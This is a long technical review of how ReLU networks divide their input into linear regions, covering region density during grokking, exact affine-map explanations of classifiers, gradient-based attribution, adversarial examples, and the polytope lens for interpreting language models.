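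In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks long after they had fitted their data. They estimated the density of borders around a data point, which they call local complexity. For their convolutional networks, they picked 50 points around the original one by moving a distance of 0.005 both ways along 25 random perpendicular directions. They passed these points through the network and counted the units that were on for some of them and off for others. The count is exact for the first layer but approximate for later ones, because the earlier layers distort the neighbourhood.

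Local complexity, averaged over many data points, fell, rose and then fell again. The final fall began after about 10,000 training steps in a network with four layers of 200 units each, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. SplineCam drawings from this phase show borders gathering around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and leaving larger regions around the training images. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration.

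During the same phase, the networks became better at classifying adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. For ResNet18, a larger convolutional network, this improvement began after about 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10. After 200,000 steps, its accuracy on adversarial examples almost matched its accuracy on ordinary test images. The pattern resembles grokking, in which a network starts to do well on test data long after fitting its training data. Humayun and colleagues also found region migration during ordinary grokking.

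Others have seen parts of this pattern. Patel and Montúfar (2024) replicated similar experiments in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) illustrates the delayed robustness with a residual network on MNIST. The observation is better supported than the explanation. Humayun and colleagues claim that grokking occurs because the borders move away, but both changes may have a common cause. The "always" in their title is also too strong, since they report that grokking does not happen with batch normalisation, which they removed from ResNet18.

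Larger linear regions don't by themselves make a network robust, either. The function 1000x is linear everywhere, but its output changes 1000 times as much as x does. Novak and colleagues studied this sensitivity more directly in 2018, using the Jacobian. According to Muthivhi and van Zyl, they found that networks are strongly robust near the training data, especially with ReLU units and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

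### A formula for the density of borders

Patel and Montúfar define local complexity more precisely, for networks with one output. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which blurs the borders, and measure the average amount of border per unit of volume around each data point. In a plane, this is the length of border per unit of area. They show that its average over the data is approximately

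LC ≈ Σ_i E[‖g_i‖ ρ(z_i)],

where ρ is the Gaussian density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and E is an average over the data and the noise. The sum leaves out any unit that can't affect the output at the input in question because the later units on every path from it are off.

The formula uses the same two quantities as the border distance. A unit contributes only near its border, where z_i is within a few σ of zero. For a single unit with z = ax and data spread evenly between −1 and 1, there is one border in an interval of length 2, so the density should be 1/2. The formula gives almost exactly 1/2 for any positive slope a much larger than σ. A steeper unit has a larger gradient, but its z is near zero over a smaller part of the interval, and the two effects cancel.

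Patel and Montúfar also show that local complexity gives an upper bound on the network's total variation over the data, a measure of how strongly its output varies there, and they suggest this as a possible link to robustness. The bound must also involve other quantities, because ReLU(x + 100) has no border near data between −1 and 1, yet multiplying it by a large weight can make the output arbitrarily steep. A low density of borders therefore implies low sensitivity only if something else limits the slopes.

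Their other results suggest why borders might thin out late in training. Networks whose internal features vary in only a few directions have lower local complexity, and low-rank weight matrices also limit it. Other studies have found that networks form such low-dimensional features during grokking.

### Where the measurements seem to conflict

The SplineCam study found that regions around images got smaller as training went on, while the 2024 study found that they got larger near the end. These findings are compatible if the SplineCam study stopped training before the final phase. In its MNIST networks, regions grew and then shrank, which matches the first fall and rise in local complexity in the 2024 study. This is only a plausible reading, because the SplineCam study measured average areas on a slice, while the 2024 study counted borders in a 25-dimensional neighbourhood.

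Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of pieces along a line through an image changes little during training. The line extends far beyond the image, so a border between pieces can move away from the image towards the decision boundary and still cross the line. The number of pieces in a whole box of input space can even rise. Wei and colleagues trained small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Between epochs 100 and 5,000, the number of pieces rose from 3,796 to 7,026 in one network, and from 5,658 to 21,263 in the same network with skip connections.

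Researchers also disagree about what a high density of regions means. In 2020, Zhang and Wu examined how dropout affects the regions. Humayun and colleagues examined data augmentation and found that it made the regions around test images smaller and more numerous in the VGG11 classifier, which they took as a sign of better generalisation. The 2024 study, however, associates lower density near the data with robustness.

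Muthivhi and van Zyl also regard fewer regions as desirable. They found that regions in networks trained without labels were on average 2.42 times as large as those in networks trained with labels on MNIST, and 3.76 times as large on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The larger areas add no evidence beyond the lower counts, because the number of regions on a slice times their average area equals the area of the slice.

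Fewer regions can also be a sign of failure, as they probably were in Qi and colleagues' overloaded networks. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that keeps SimSiam, a self-supervised method, from giving every image nearly the same representation. By about step 150, the network had only around 5 percent of its initial regions. The spread of its representations, a more common warning sign, didn't begin its gradual decline until step 400. Region density is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the network still performs its task.

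### Training for larger regions

Any method that enlarges the regions through training, such as the one in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, must move the units' inputs away from zero at the training points, make their gradients smaller there, or both. This follows from the formula for border distance.

This can go only so far before accuracy drops. If a single region contained all the data, the network would be an affine function on them, and a deep classifier would do no better than a linear one. On a task that no linear classifier can solve, some borders have to pass between the data points. The point at which accuracy starts to drop depends on the task and the network.

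### Tiny regions in a nearly linear neighbourhood

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of local linearity in deep learning CT denoising networks*, measured how far an affine map stays exact in one network and how far it stays a good approximation. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.9 million ReLU units to turn quarter-dose computed tomography (CT) images of the lung into normal-dose ones. CT builds images of the body from X-rays, and a lower dose of radiation makes the images noisier.

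To measure the exact regions, Fan and colleagues added an artificial round lesion to a scan and raised its contrast in very small steps while recording the state of every unit. They varied the contrast from 0 to 0.02 per millimetre, the unit in which CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. A change of around 10⁻⁸ moved the network into another region. On the scale of the network's inputs, that is not far above the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. Yet the Jacobians hardly changed. When they plotted the Jacobians for five output pixels at contrasts from 0.01 to 0.018, the curves for each pixel were very similar.

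They then looked for the smallest set of affine maps that would suffice for a range of lesions. They varied contrast from 0.005 to 0.08 together with a second feature, such as the lesion's size, on a grid of 900 combinations. They computed the Jacobian at the centre of the grid and used it to predict the network's output everywhere else. If the average error exceeded 5 percent of the pixel values at any point, they computed a new Jacobian at the worst point and repeated the process.

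Three or four maps were enough for each pair of features. Four also covered a grid of 8,000 combinations of contrast, size and background intensity. With so few maps, at least one must cover a range of contrasts more than a million times as wide as the change that takes the network out of an exact region. Because the network has 1.9 million units, each switch can change the Jacobian very slightly, and many of the changes may cancel out. Sattelberg and colleagues found similar redundancy in handwritten-digit classifiers, where they could group regions into clusters and keep much of the accuracy.

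A threshold stricter than 5 percent would require more maps. Noise alone accounted for much of the allowed error, since a Jacobian from one noisy image had an average error of 2.96 percent on other noisy versions of the same image. The error is also measured relative to the pixel values, not to the change in them, so predicting no change would give a low error for a small perturbation. This problem matters less for the lesion experiments, where contrast varies by a factor of 16.

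A GELU version of the network, which has no exact linear regions, needed about as many maps as the original and had a noise error of only 0.74 percent. A transformer-based denoiser had a lower noise error, 0.44 percent, but needed substantially more maps to cover the lesion features. So one network can be closer to linear than another for one kind of change and less linear for a different kind.

The approximation was also less accurate in some conditions. In a network trained on one-eighth-dose images, the noise error rose to 4.31 percent. For lesions with spikes, some inputs stayed above the 5 percent threshold even when Fan and colleagues computed the Jacobian at the same lesion. This can happen because the Jacobian came from one noisy image and the error was an average over 50 others.

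The error also depended on anatomy. When they took the Jacobian from a different part of the lung, the error stayed below 5 percent for two of the three parts they tried, but reached 5.2 to 5.9 percent for the third. The four maps cover changes in three features of one lesion on one background, while the image patch around it has 3,025 pixels that can all vary.

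## Does the exact linear map at an input explain a classifier's decision?

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its weights show how much each feature counts. A ReLU classifier does the same within each linear region, but also adds a constant. Several methods therefore explain its decision on an input by reading off the weights that apply there. These weights are exact, but they may apply only in a very small region, and they don't explain every aspect of the decision.

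### Reading off the weights

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, introduced a method called OpenBox. It runs an input through the network, records the activation pattern and multiplies out the masked weight matrices. The class probabilities are then

softmax(A_x x + b_x),

which is an ordinary linear classifier. Row i of A_x has one weight for each feature, and Chu and colleagues use these weights to explain the score for class i. (With two classes, only the difference between the rows affects the decision.) The inequalities that define the region show in addition why this classifier applies to the input and not some other one.

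OpenBox goes through the training data and stores a new classifier whenever an input has an activation pattern it hasn't seen before, rather than searching for every region. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues use essentially the same procedure, which they call unwrapping, in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). Both groups worked with small networks, some of which predict numbers rather than classes.

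| Study | Task | Hidden units | Training inputs | Regions they occupy | Inputs per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Points in a plane | 22 | 20,000 | 266 | 75 |
| Chu and colleagues | Ankle boots or bags | 10 | 8,000 | 78 | 103 |
| Chu and colleagues | Coats or pullovers | 10 | 8,000 | 23 | 348 |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | A noisy wave | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | Two concentric circles | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 3 |
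| Sudjianto and colleagues | Boston house prices | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 2.6 |
| Sudjianto and colleagues | Consumer credit | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 |

Inputs can be spread very unevenly across regions, which the averages don't show. Chu and colleagues also trained a network to tell coats from pullovers, with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero, which made the explanations easier to read. One of its 18 regions contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and the linear classifier there was right on 89.4 percent of them. They describe this as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which putting a few difficult images in other regions lets the network separate the rest better.

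Even if that one classifier were wrong on every image outside its region, it would still label 88.0 percent of the training set correctly, compared with 84.7 percent for ordinary logistic regression. Most of the network's advantage on the training images therefore seems to have come from finding a better linear classifier rather than from having several.

### One explanation per customer

The consumer-credit network, at the other extreme, has almost as many regions as training records. In 98.2 percent of its regions, Sudjianto and colleagues found either a single record or only records with the same outcome. They take this as a sign that the network has too many parameters, and they doubt that the weights in such regions are reliable. The weights still describe the network exactly, but one or two records are far too few to support a conclusion about how borrowers behave.

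Sudjianto and colleagues then merged neighbouring regions with similar weights and fitted a new linear model to each merged group. On the credit data, this produced a single logistic regression. Over 100 repetitions, merging left 1.55 groups on average, and the merged models had a mean AUC of 0.805, against 0.800 for the original networks. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. So thousands of exact explanations can differ in detail even when one linear model predicts just as well. The CT denoiser also had tiny regions and nearly constant Jacobians.

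Merging loses exactness, because the new models describe the data rather than the original network. It also works only where the function is already close to linear. For the concentric circles, the mean AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872.

In a study of home loans, Sudjianto and colleagues used a network with only two layers of five units. Its training data fell into 62 regions. The classifier from the largest region had an AUC of 0.834 on all the training loans, close to the whole network's 0.843 on test loans. They could also check that the weights had the signs lenders expect, such as a higher credit score lowering the predicted risk of default. An exact map suits this check well because each weight has the same sign for every loan in the region.

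Deeper networks spread inputs more thinly across their linear regions. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, computed the same exact maps for networks of up to 28 units. On a health survey, the most crowded region held 66.6 percent of the test records in a network with one hidden layer, but 5.4 percent in a network with three. On a set of emails, the test data occupied 507 regions of the three-layer network, and 235 of these contained no training email. A list of the maps used on the training emails would therefore have lacked nearly half of those needed for the test emails.

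### Gradient times input

A weight measures sensitivity, that is, how fast a score changes with a feature. People who ask why a score is high often want contributions instead, which add up to the score. For a single score f with gradient g at the input x, the exact map gives

f(x) = g1x1 + g2x2 + … + gnxn + b_x.

The products g_i x_i are known as gradient times input. In a bias-free network they add up to the whole score. Otherwise the score also includes the net bias b_x, which can be large. The network with four pieces has gradient (1, 3) at the input (1, 0.5), so the two features contribute 1 and 1.5, but the net bias of −1.5 reduces the output to 1.

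Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, divide the net bias among the units it comes from. They multiply each bias by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. In the four-piece network, h1 has a bias of −1 and an output weight of 2, so it contributes −2. The output's own bias contributes 0.5, and the sum is −1.5. The gradient and these bias terms together make up the full gradient. They report that batch normalisation, whose stored averages act as extra biases, often contributes much larger constants than the ordinary bias parameters. An explanation that omits b_x may therefore omit much of the score.

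The net bias's share of the score also depends on where the input scale has its zero. If a programmer subtracts the average image from every input and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate, the network computes the same function with the same gradients. But the values x_i have changed, so their contributions change too, and the net bias changes to make up the difference. A black pixel with value 0 contributes nothing before the subtraction but may contribute a lot after it.

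Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this trouble is hard to avoid with any saliency map, which gives one importance score to each input feature. They want the map to be constant within a region, and they want it to be complete, meaning that the map and the input together determine the output. An affine function of n features has n + 1 parameters, so in general n scores can't do both. (Bias-free networks are an exception.)

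Their example is a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are greater than 1. Integrated gradients, a popular complete method, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline, here the origin, to the input, then multiplies each component of that average by the change in the corresponding feature. At (4, 4) it assigns 10 to x1 and 6 to x2. At (1.5, 1.5) it assigns 2.5 to x1 and 3.5 to x2, ranking x2 above x1. Yet the same affine map applies at both inputs, and under that map the output is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2.

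### When neighbouring inputs get different weights

The exact weights at one input may differ greatly from those at a nearby input. In Chu and colleagues' networks, an image and its nearest neighbour among the sampled images had the same weights only about half the time, so it matters how much the weights differed in the other cases.

In a deep network with random weights, the linear maps at nearby inputs can be almost unrelated. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of untrained networks with one input and 200 ReLU units in each layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which successive values are uncorrelated.

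The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths from input to output on which every unit is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in a layer and that, for any two inputs, a quarter of the units are on for both. Half the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so the fraction of shared paths halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2^L after L layers, which is less than one in ten million for 24 layers.

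Skip connections slow the decline, so that the correlation is (3/4)^L, and adding batch normalisation makes it fall only in proportion to 1/√L. The assumption about shared units can't hold for inputs that are extremely close, since two inputs in the same region have identical gradients. The analysis also covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as a network learns.

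Training doesn't remove the problem entirely, though. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) found changes to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, too small for a person to see, that greatly altered the explanation but left the predicted label the same. They found such changes for simple gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. In the examples that *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces, the highlighted pixels move to parts of the picture that people would not consider important.

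These are worst cases, because Ghorbani and Abid chose the changes to disrupt the explanation, and they don't show that the gradients were wrong. A change that overturns the gradient of a class score must have moved the image into a region where the network responds differently, and a faithful account of the network's sensitivity should change with it. The result is a problem for anyone who uses the gradient at one image to describe how the network treats images of that kind.

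### Averaging over a neighbourhood

One response is to describe how the classifier behaves near the input instead of exactly at it. SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the classifier's outputs on many randomly changed versions of the input. LIME doesn't need the network's weights, so it works with any classifier.

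The function |x| shows what these methods gain and lose. Its exact slope is 1 at x = 0.1 and −1 at x = −0.1. If we average the slope over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, we get about 0.08 and −0.08, so the explanation now changes little between the two inputs. A least-squares line fitted to the same noisy samples has the same slopes on average, which is a general property of Gaussian noise and makes the two methods closer relatives than they look. (LIME in practice often uses other kinds of changes and gives more weight to samples near the input.)

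But a slope of 0.08 is wrong for any small change at x = 0.1, where the function's slope is exactly 1. The fitted line also has a value of about 0.80 there, while the function's value is 0.1. The result also depends on the amount of noise. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the average slope at x = 0.1 is practically 1. The user therefore has to choose a noise scale, which the exact map doesn't require.

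Chu and colleagues saw this loss of accuracy on 600 sampled images of coats and pullovers. The outputs of LIME's local models differed greatly from the network's predictions, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. LIME's explanations also agreed less between nearest neighbours than OpenBox's did, even though LIME fits each local model to a neighbourhood. LIME draws new random samples for every image, which may add variation.

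### Are classifiers too linear?

Fragile explanations suggest that networks are very nonlinear around ordinary images, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in their influential paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear.

Suppose that a score is w1x1 + … + wnxn, and that an attacker may change each input by at most e. The best choice is to add e where the weight is positive and subtract e where it is negative. Every term then raises the score, and the total change is

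e(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|).

With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and e = 0.1, the score rises by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the terms would cancel, and the typical change would be only about 0.14. For a fixed change per input, the total grows with the number of inputs, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel of an image can add up to a large change in the score.

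To attack a network, Goodfellow and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, which measures how poorly the classifier does on the correct label, in place of the weights. They add e times the sign of each gradient entry to the corresponding pixel. This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several affine functions, misclassified 89.4 percent of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of such a simple attack as evidence for their explanation, since the gradient at the original image would be a poor guide if it changed sharply nearby.

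*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear explanation of adversarial examples with a method that finds every linear region along a line. The explanation assumes that the network is linear between an image and its adversarial version, which would put both in the same region. They lay in different regions, and the line towards the adversarial version tended to cross more borders than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption.

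These crossings rule out exact linearity, but the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues requires much less. The attack works if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction over the distance moved, and an input can cross thousands of borders between linear regions without the network's Jacobian changing much. The larger number of crossings may even follow from the attack's success, because a direction that strongly changes the output probably also strongly changes the inputs of many hidden units, which carries more of them through zero. Testing the weaker claim requires comparing the output change predicted from the gradient with the actual change.

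### Training for linearity

Such a comparison is the basis of a training method from Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at x and ∇ℓ(x) its gradient. For a small change d to the input, the linear prediction is off by

|ℓ(x + d) − ℓ(x) − dᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

Qin and colleagues search for the allowed change that makes this error largest, and call the largest error γ. For every allowed change, it follows that

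ℓ(x + d) ≤ ℓ(x) + |dᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

During training, Qin and colleagues penalise both γ and the size of the linear term at the change they found. Both penalties are necessary because a perfectly linear function can still be very steep. They report that the method makes classifiers more robust and that its inner search takes far fewer steps than the one in ordinary adversarial training, where a network learns from adversarial examples.

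This is compatible with the claim that linearity causes adversarial examples. If the loss is close to linear, an attacker can raise it by at most about e times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so a small gradient means a small effect. Without that linearity, the loss can have a small gradient at every training image but rise steeply close to that image. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to many small slopes that add up, and the second penalty in Qin and colleagues' method directly reduces those slopes.

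*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) applies a similar penalty to adversarial training that uses only one-step attacks, which takes less computation. Such training sometimes suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks. The paper links this failure to a rise in the linearity error. A one-step attack relies on the gradient at the original image, so training can make the attack fail by curving the loss near that image, without making the network more robust.

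### What happens when the input changes

An explanation in terms of weights implies predictions about how altering the input will change the output. Chu and colleagues tested this by setting the most heavily weighted pixels of an image to zero. Zeroing the pixels that OpenBox picked changed the predicted probabilities more than zeroing those LIME picked, and changed more predicted labels. But they ran this test on the networks with constrained weights, where one region held over 98 percent of the training images. Such a network is almost a single linear classifier, which makes it easier to predict the effect of altering an image from the linear map at that image.

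Srinivas and Fleuret worked with larger networks. When they blacked out the pixels ranked most important to a VGG-16 classifier, several ranking methods did no better than random choice, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the network's output wherever they are. They therefore removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, and the output changed less when they ranked pixels with their map, built from full gradients, than with SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or plain gradients. In a second test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every image and trained a new classifier on the altered images. Its accuracy fell the most when they used their map to choose the pixels.

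To draw that map, they took absolute values, rescaled each layer's terms and added them up, so the map no longer reproduces the output. They got better results without the absolute values on a task where signs matter, which was to turn an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. The tests therefore support the claim that the map ranks pixels usefully, but they don't support the exact decomposition behind it.

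Barua and colleagues propose using the exact map for "what-if" analysis, in which a developer changes a feature and calculates the new output without rerunning the network. They measured how often this would be valid on 30 test flowers from the Iris data set, with features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In a network with one hidden layer, 26.7 percent of the flowers were more than 0.5 from the nearest border of their linear region, so any change of that size would keep them inside it. With three hidden layers, the share was 6.7 percent, or two flowers, and the median distance to the border was 0.109.

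The figures for the deeper networks are rough because Barua and colleagues divide each unit's input by the length of its weight vector rather than the length of its gradient with respect to the network's input. These lengths are the same only in the first layer. The curves also show the number of border crossings, not errors. Even so, a tenth of a standard deviation is a small change for a flower measurement, and this network has only 28 hidden units.

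The exact map at an input shows which way and how fast each score will move under a small change. That is enough to check the sign of an effect or construct an attack, provided the map stays approximately right over that change. It doesn't show what a larger change would do, or which features would change the decision if they were different. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has value 1 and gradient 0 at x = 2, so the full gradient attributes the entire output to the constant. This attribution is correct for every x above 1, but lowering x to 0 changes the output to 0.

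## Are linear regions useful units for explaining a network?

The affine map at one input doesn't show what a network does elsewhere, and a large network has too many maps to study one at a time. Some researchers have therefore asked whether the whole network could be explained in terms of its linear regions, individually or in groups.

### Each layer picks a map

Balestriero and Baraniuk supplied much of the theory behind this idea in 2018, in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*. A spline is a function made of simple pieces, each of which applies in its own part of the input space. Normally one has to record where each piece applies. For a convex function made of affine pieces, one can instead evaluate every piece and take the largest:

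z(x) = max(a1x + b1, …, aRx + bR).

For example, max(−2x − 1, 0, 2x − 1) approximates x² with three of its tangents. At x = 0.8 the three pieces equal −2.6, 0 and 0.6, and the largest, 0.6, is close to the true value of 0.64. Taking the maximum selects the region and the affine map in one step.

A ReLU unit computes the maximum of two affine functions, 0 and w·x + b. A layer is a set of such maxima, which Balestriero and Baraniuk call a max-affine spline operator, and a network is a chain of these operators. Each layer applies the affine map for the region that contains its input. The resulting matrices are the same as those obtained from ReLU masks.

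### Groups of regions as features

Researchers who study a network's inner workings usually look for parts with a recognisable meaning. A part with one meaning is monosemantic, but single units are often polysemantic, which means they have several. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers often look for meaningful directions instead of single units. These directions are weighted combinations of units.

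Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, argue that directions in activation space aren't enough to explain a network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but their directions then overlap, and one feature partly activates another. ReLUs can remove this interference if it stays below their thresholds, so the strength of an activation matters as well as its direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's prediction changed to cheetah, even though the direction of the activations stayed the same.

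"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes treating a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar affine maps as a feature, an approach it calls the polytope lens. The polytopes divide the space of activations at a chosen layer, and the units from that layer up to some later one determine their borders. Each polytope has a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which of those units are active.

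Black and colleagues compare two codes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions in which the codes differ. For 1011 and 1001, the distance is 1. Two polytopes on either side of a border normally differ in one unit, so they expect polytopes with similar codes to have similar maps, as long as no unit has unusually large weights. This can only be true on average, because each unit that switches adds 1 to the distance, but some units change the Jacobian much more than others.

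### Codes for smooth activation functions

The language model that Black and colleagues used in their experiments, GPT2-small, uses GELU, so it has no exact linear regions. They still gave each unit a 1 if it was above a threshold and a 0 if it was below. They also describe a more careful treatment, from a second 2018 paper by Balestriero and Baraniuk, that replaces the ones and zeros with probabilities. Each unit then applies an average of its affine pieces, weighted by those probabilities.

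In Swish, for example, the two pieces are 0 and z, and the probability of the second is the sigmoid of z. At z = 2 this probability is about 0.88, so the averaged map multiplies z by 0.88 and gives the correct output, 1.76. But the true slope of Swish at that point is about 1.09, because the probability rises with z, so the averaged map gives the wrong response to a small change in z.

### What the clusters contained

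Black and colleagues first tested whether small parts of activation space have a single meaning. They used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, to cluster activations from InceptionV1 and GPT2-small. Most clusters looked monosemantic, with each covering a single subject such as one kind of animal, DNA sequences, or words for a particular emotional state.

This result doesn't depend on polytopes. If a network gives similar activations to similar inputs, nearby activations will have similar meanings whether or not there are borders between them. HDBSCAN also leaves out points that don't belong to a dense group, so the result doesn't apply to every activation.

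Clustering the spline codes tests the idea more directly. In GPT2-small, one cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and a cluster from later layers contained different terms for patient groups in medical trials. Others contained decimal points in numbers or references to spans of time. Black and colleagues found these groupings mildly surprising because the codes discard the sizes of the activations. They note, however, that a code still confines an activation to a small region.

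Codes preserve a lot of information about distance even when the borders have no meaning. If many randomly oriented hyperplanes pass through the origin, the fraction that separates two vectors is about the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Vectors 18 degrees apart differ in about a tenth of their code, and vectors 90 degrees apart differ in about half. Clusters of codes should therefore resemble clusters of activations even with random borders. This means that meaningful clusters aren't evidence that training put the borders in meaningful places.

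Black and colleagues also looked for directions that keep their meaning across many polytopes. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes each activation as a sum of a few shared components, to find 64 directions in the fourth layer of GPT2-small. These directions were largely monosemantic, and the researchers found similar ones in InceptionV1. These results count against a strong version of the polytope lens, in which a direction's meaning would usually change between polytopes.

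### Are there more borders between classes?

If borders separate concepts, there should be more of them between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues measured the density of borders between two images by dividing the Hamming distance between their codes by the distance between their activations. In a trained InceptionV1, the average density was higher for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it was larger in later layers. An untrained network didn't show the same pattern.

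Some of this difference could come from geometry. If the borders were random hyperplanes through the origin and all activations had the same length, the number of borders between two activations would be proportional to the angle between them, but the straight-line distance would grow more slowly. Going from 60 to 90 degrees would raise the measured density by about 6 percent. A trained network probably places images of different classes at wider angles, so it could show a higher density between classes even if its borders were unrelated to meaning. The comparison with the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because the untrained network's activations may not separate the classes.

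Black and colleagues also made a second measurement that is less prone to this problem, moving between activations along curved paths that avoid moving in towards the origin. They report a similar difference between classes. Along one such path through several classes, the density was highest where the predicted class changed most, though they describe this trend as relatively weak and the evidence as tentative.

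### Scaling an activation

Black and colleagues also predicted that scaling an activation would change the predicted class where the activation crossed many borders between linear regions. If so, a direction would keep its meaning only over a certain range of strengths, and dense borders would mark the limits of that range.

Scaling activations down produced a peak in the density of borders about halfway to the origin. The peak appeared in every direction tested, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. Scaling activations up made the borders sparser, yet the predicted class still changed many times. The paper concludes that dense borders mark only the lower end of the range.

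The prediction fails at the upper end because a class change happens where two scores are equal, which can be in the middle of a linear region. Suppose that, as an activation grows by t within one region, the score for cougar is 5 + t and the score for cheetah is 1 + 2t. The answer changes from cougar to cheetah at t = 4 without any unit switching. A ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, so any later class changes happen without crossing a border.

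### Objections and replies

Readers of the work pointed out that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so we can't tell what a network has learned from the fact that it has them. To be useful, the polytope lens has to make a trained network easier to understand. The differences between trained and untrained networks are some evidence that training arranges the borders in a particular way, but they don't show that this arrangement helps explain the network. Black and colleagues write that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions and would need to predict more to justify the extra difficulty.

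Another objection was that a network doesn't have to be linear to be explained through directions. Researchers can interpret the directions before and after a nonlinear step, then explain how the step turns one set into the other, as they have done for a small network that performs modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). Black and colleagues replied that the explanation still has to include the nonlinearity. This is true, but it may include it as a rule for combining directions, without referring to polytopes.

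Transformers raise a more specific problem because they rescale activations before each layer by an amount that depends on every feature present. If a feature's meaning depended on being in a particular polytope, an unrelated feature could change that meaning by altering the overall scale. Training should therefore favour encoding meaning in directions, which rescaling doesn't change. Black and colleagues agreed that this was reasonable and noted that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If all the borders pass through the origin, each polytope extends outwards without limit and is essentially a set of directions.

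In that case strength no longer matters, but the linear map still differs from cone to cone, as in any bias-free network. For a direction to have the same meaning in every cone, the maps would have to be similar.

Clusters of polytopes also provide no way to combine features. With directions, one can add "sunny day" to an activation for a duck and hope to get a duck on a sunny day. Black and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of clusters, comparing clustering to a dictionary from which only one entry can be used at a time.

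Sharkey, Braun and Millidge soon returned to directions. In December 2022, they published early results on sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and represent each activation as a sum of a few of them. In 2025, Sharkey, Braun and others introduced a method that splits a network's weights into components, only a few of which should be needed for any one input. They tested it on toy networks.

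### Larger regions in language models

Other researchers have studied much larger regions. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took a language model's activations for two prompts, just after the first layer, and moved gradually from one to the other. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. They call the areas where the output barely changes stable regions. For prompts with similar meanings, the output changed more evenly along the way, which they take to mean that both prompts lie in one stable region.

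Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights showed an almost steady change. The path between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed one border between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign in the last layer alone. These gates are smooth, so their sign changes aren't borders of exact linear regions. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence about size as indirect, and one family of models, Gemma, was an exception. Still, if a single change in behaviour goes with hundreds of sign changes, individual sign changes are a poor guide to behaviour.

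In 2023, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar derived features from the way a language model's layers partition their inputs into regions, and found that these features helped to detect toxic text. The partition therefore contains useful information about a text, but a feature can help to classify texts without explaining how the model processes them.

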